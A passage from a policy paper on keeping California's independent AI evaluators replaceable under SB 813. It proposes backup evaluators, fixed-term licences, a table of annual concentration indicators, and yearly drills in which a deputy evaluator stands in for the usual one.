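Each evaluator should have a plan for its own failure before it gets a licence. The plan would name a backup evaluator for each client and give the backup the right to use the original evaluator's tests. AB 1405 already requires auditors to keep the evidence for their findings for ten years, but they keep it themselves, and a bankrupt evaluator might not preserve it. An independent custodian could hold encrypted copies. Contracts with developers should allow the backup to see those files, since negotiating new confidentiality agreements could otherwise take longer than the assessment.

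The rules also need to define what a developer can do in the meantime. A reasonable compromise would let existing products continue but delay new releases until the deputy had tested them for the most serious dangers. Allowing untested releases would let the developer benefit from its evaluator's failure, but if it had to stop everything, it would suffer for somebody else's mistake and would press the regulator to overlook the next one.

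The regulator would then have to reconsider the suspended evaluator's old reports. They would still be valid if the evaluator had merely run out of money, but if it had been careless, the deputy should repeat the most important tests first.

Fixed-term licences would let the agency drop a mediocre evaluator by declining to renew its licence, without having to prove misconduct. Early versions of SB 813 gave designations a renewable three-year term, but the final law sets no term. The agency should stagger renewal dates to avoid a queue like Europe's for medical certificates.

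### What to measure each year

SB 813 requires each IVO to report annually on its methods and on any relevant changes in its governance or funding, starting no sooner than a year after its designation. These reports would also be a good place to collect figures on replaceability. The warning signs below are starting points that a regulator should adjust with experience.

| Indicator | Warning sign |
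|---|---|
| Evaluators eligible for each developer in each risk area, after every conflict and rotation rule | Fewer than three |
| Largest evaluator's share of the work in each risk area | Over half for two years |
| Largest developer's share of each evaluator's fees, staff time and free computing | Over 15 per cent of fees, or over half of staff time |
| Largest donor's share of each evaluator's other funding | Over half |
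| Share of time that evaluators are busy in each risk area | Above (N − 1)/N |
| Time from application to licence, and number of new evaluators | Over a year, or no new evaluators for two years |
| Planted faults that two evaluators both miss | Many more than independent errors would produce |
| Assessments with a refused document, a blocked interview or a disputed redaction | A rising share at any developer |

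The agency should calculate the first indicator itself, because an evaluator may not know whom the others consult for or when they have to rotate off. It could publish the number of eligible evaluators for each developer without revealing confidential contracts. An average would hide shortages, since it would be above three even if five developers had four eligible evaluators each and a sixth had none.

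Staff time needs a more generous limit than fees do, since an embedded team can occupy much of a small evaluator for months.

None of these figures shows how long it would take to replace an evaluator, so the agency should rehearse replacing one. Once a year it could tell a developer that its usual evaluator was unavailable for one test, and count the days the deputy evaluator took to get access, obtain the right files and produce a first result.
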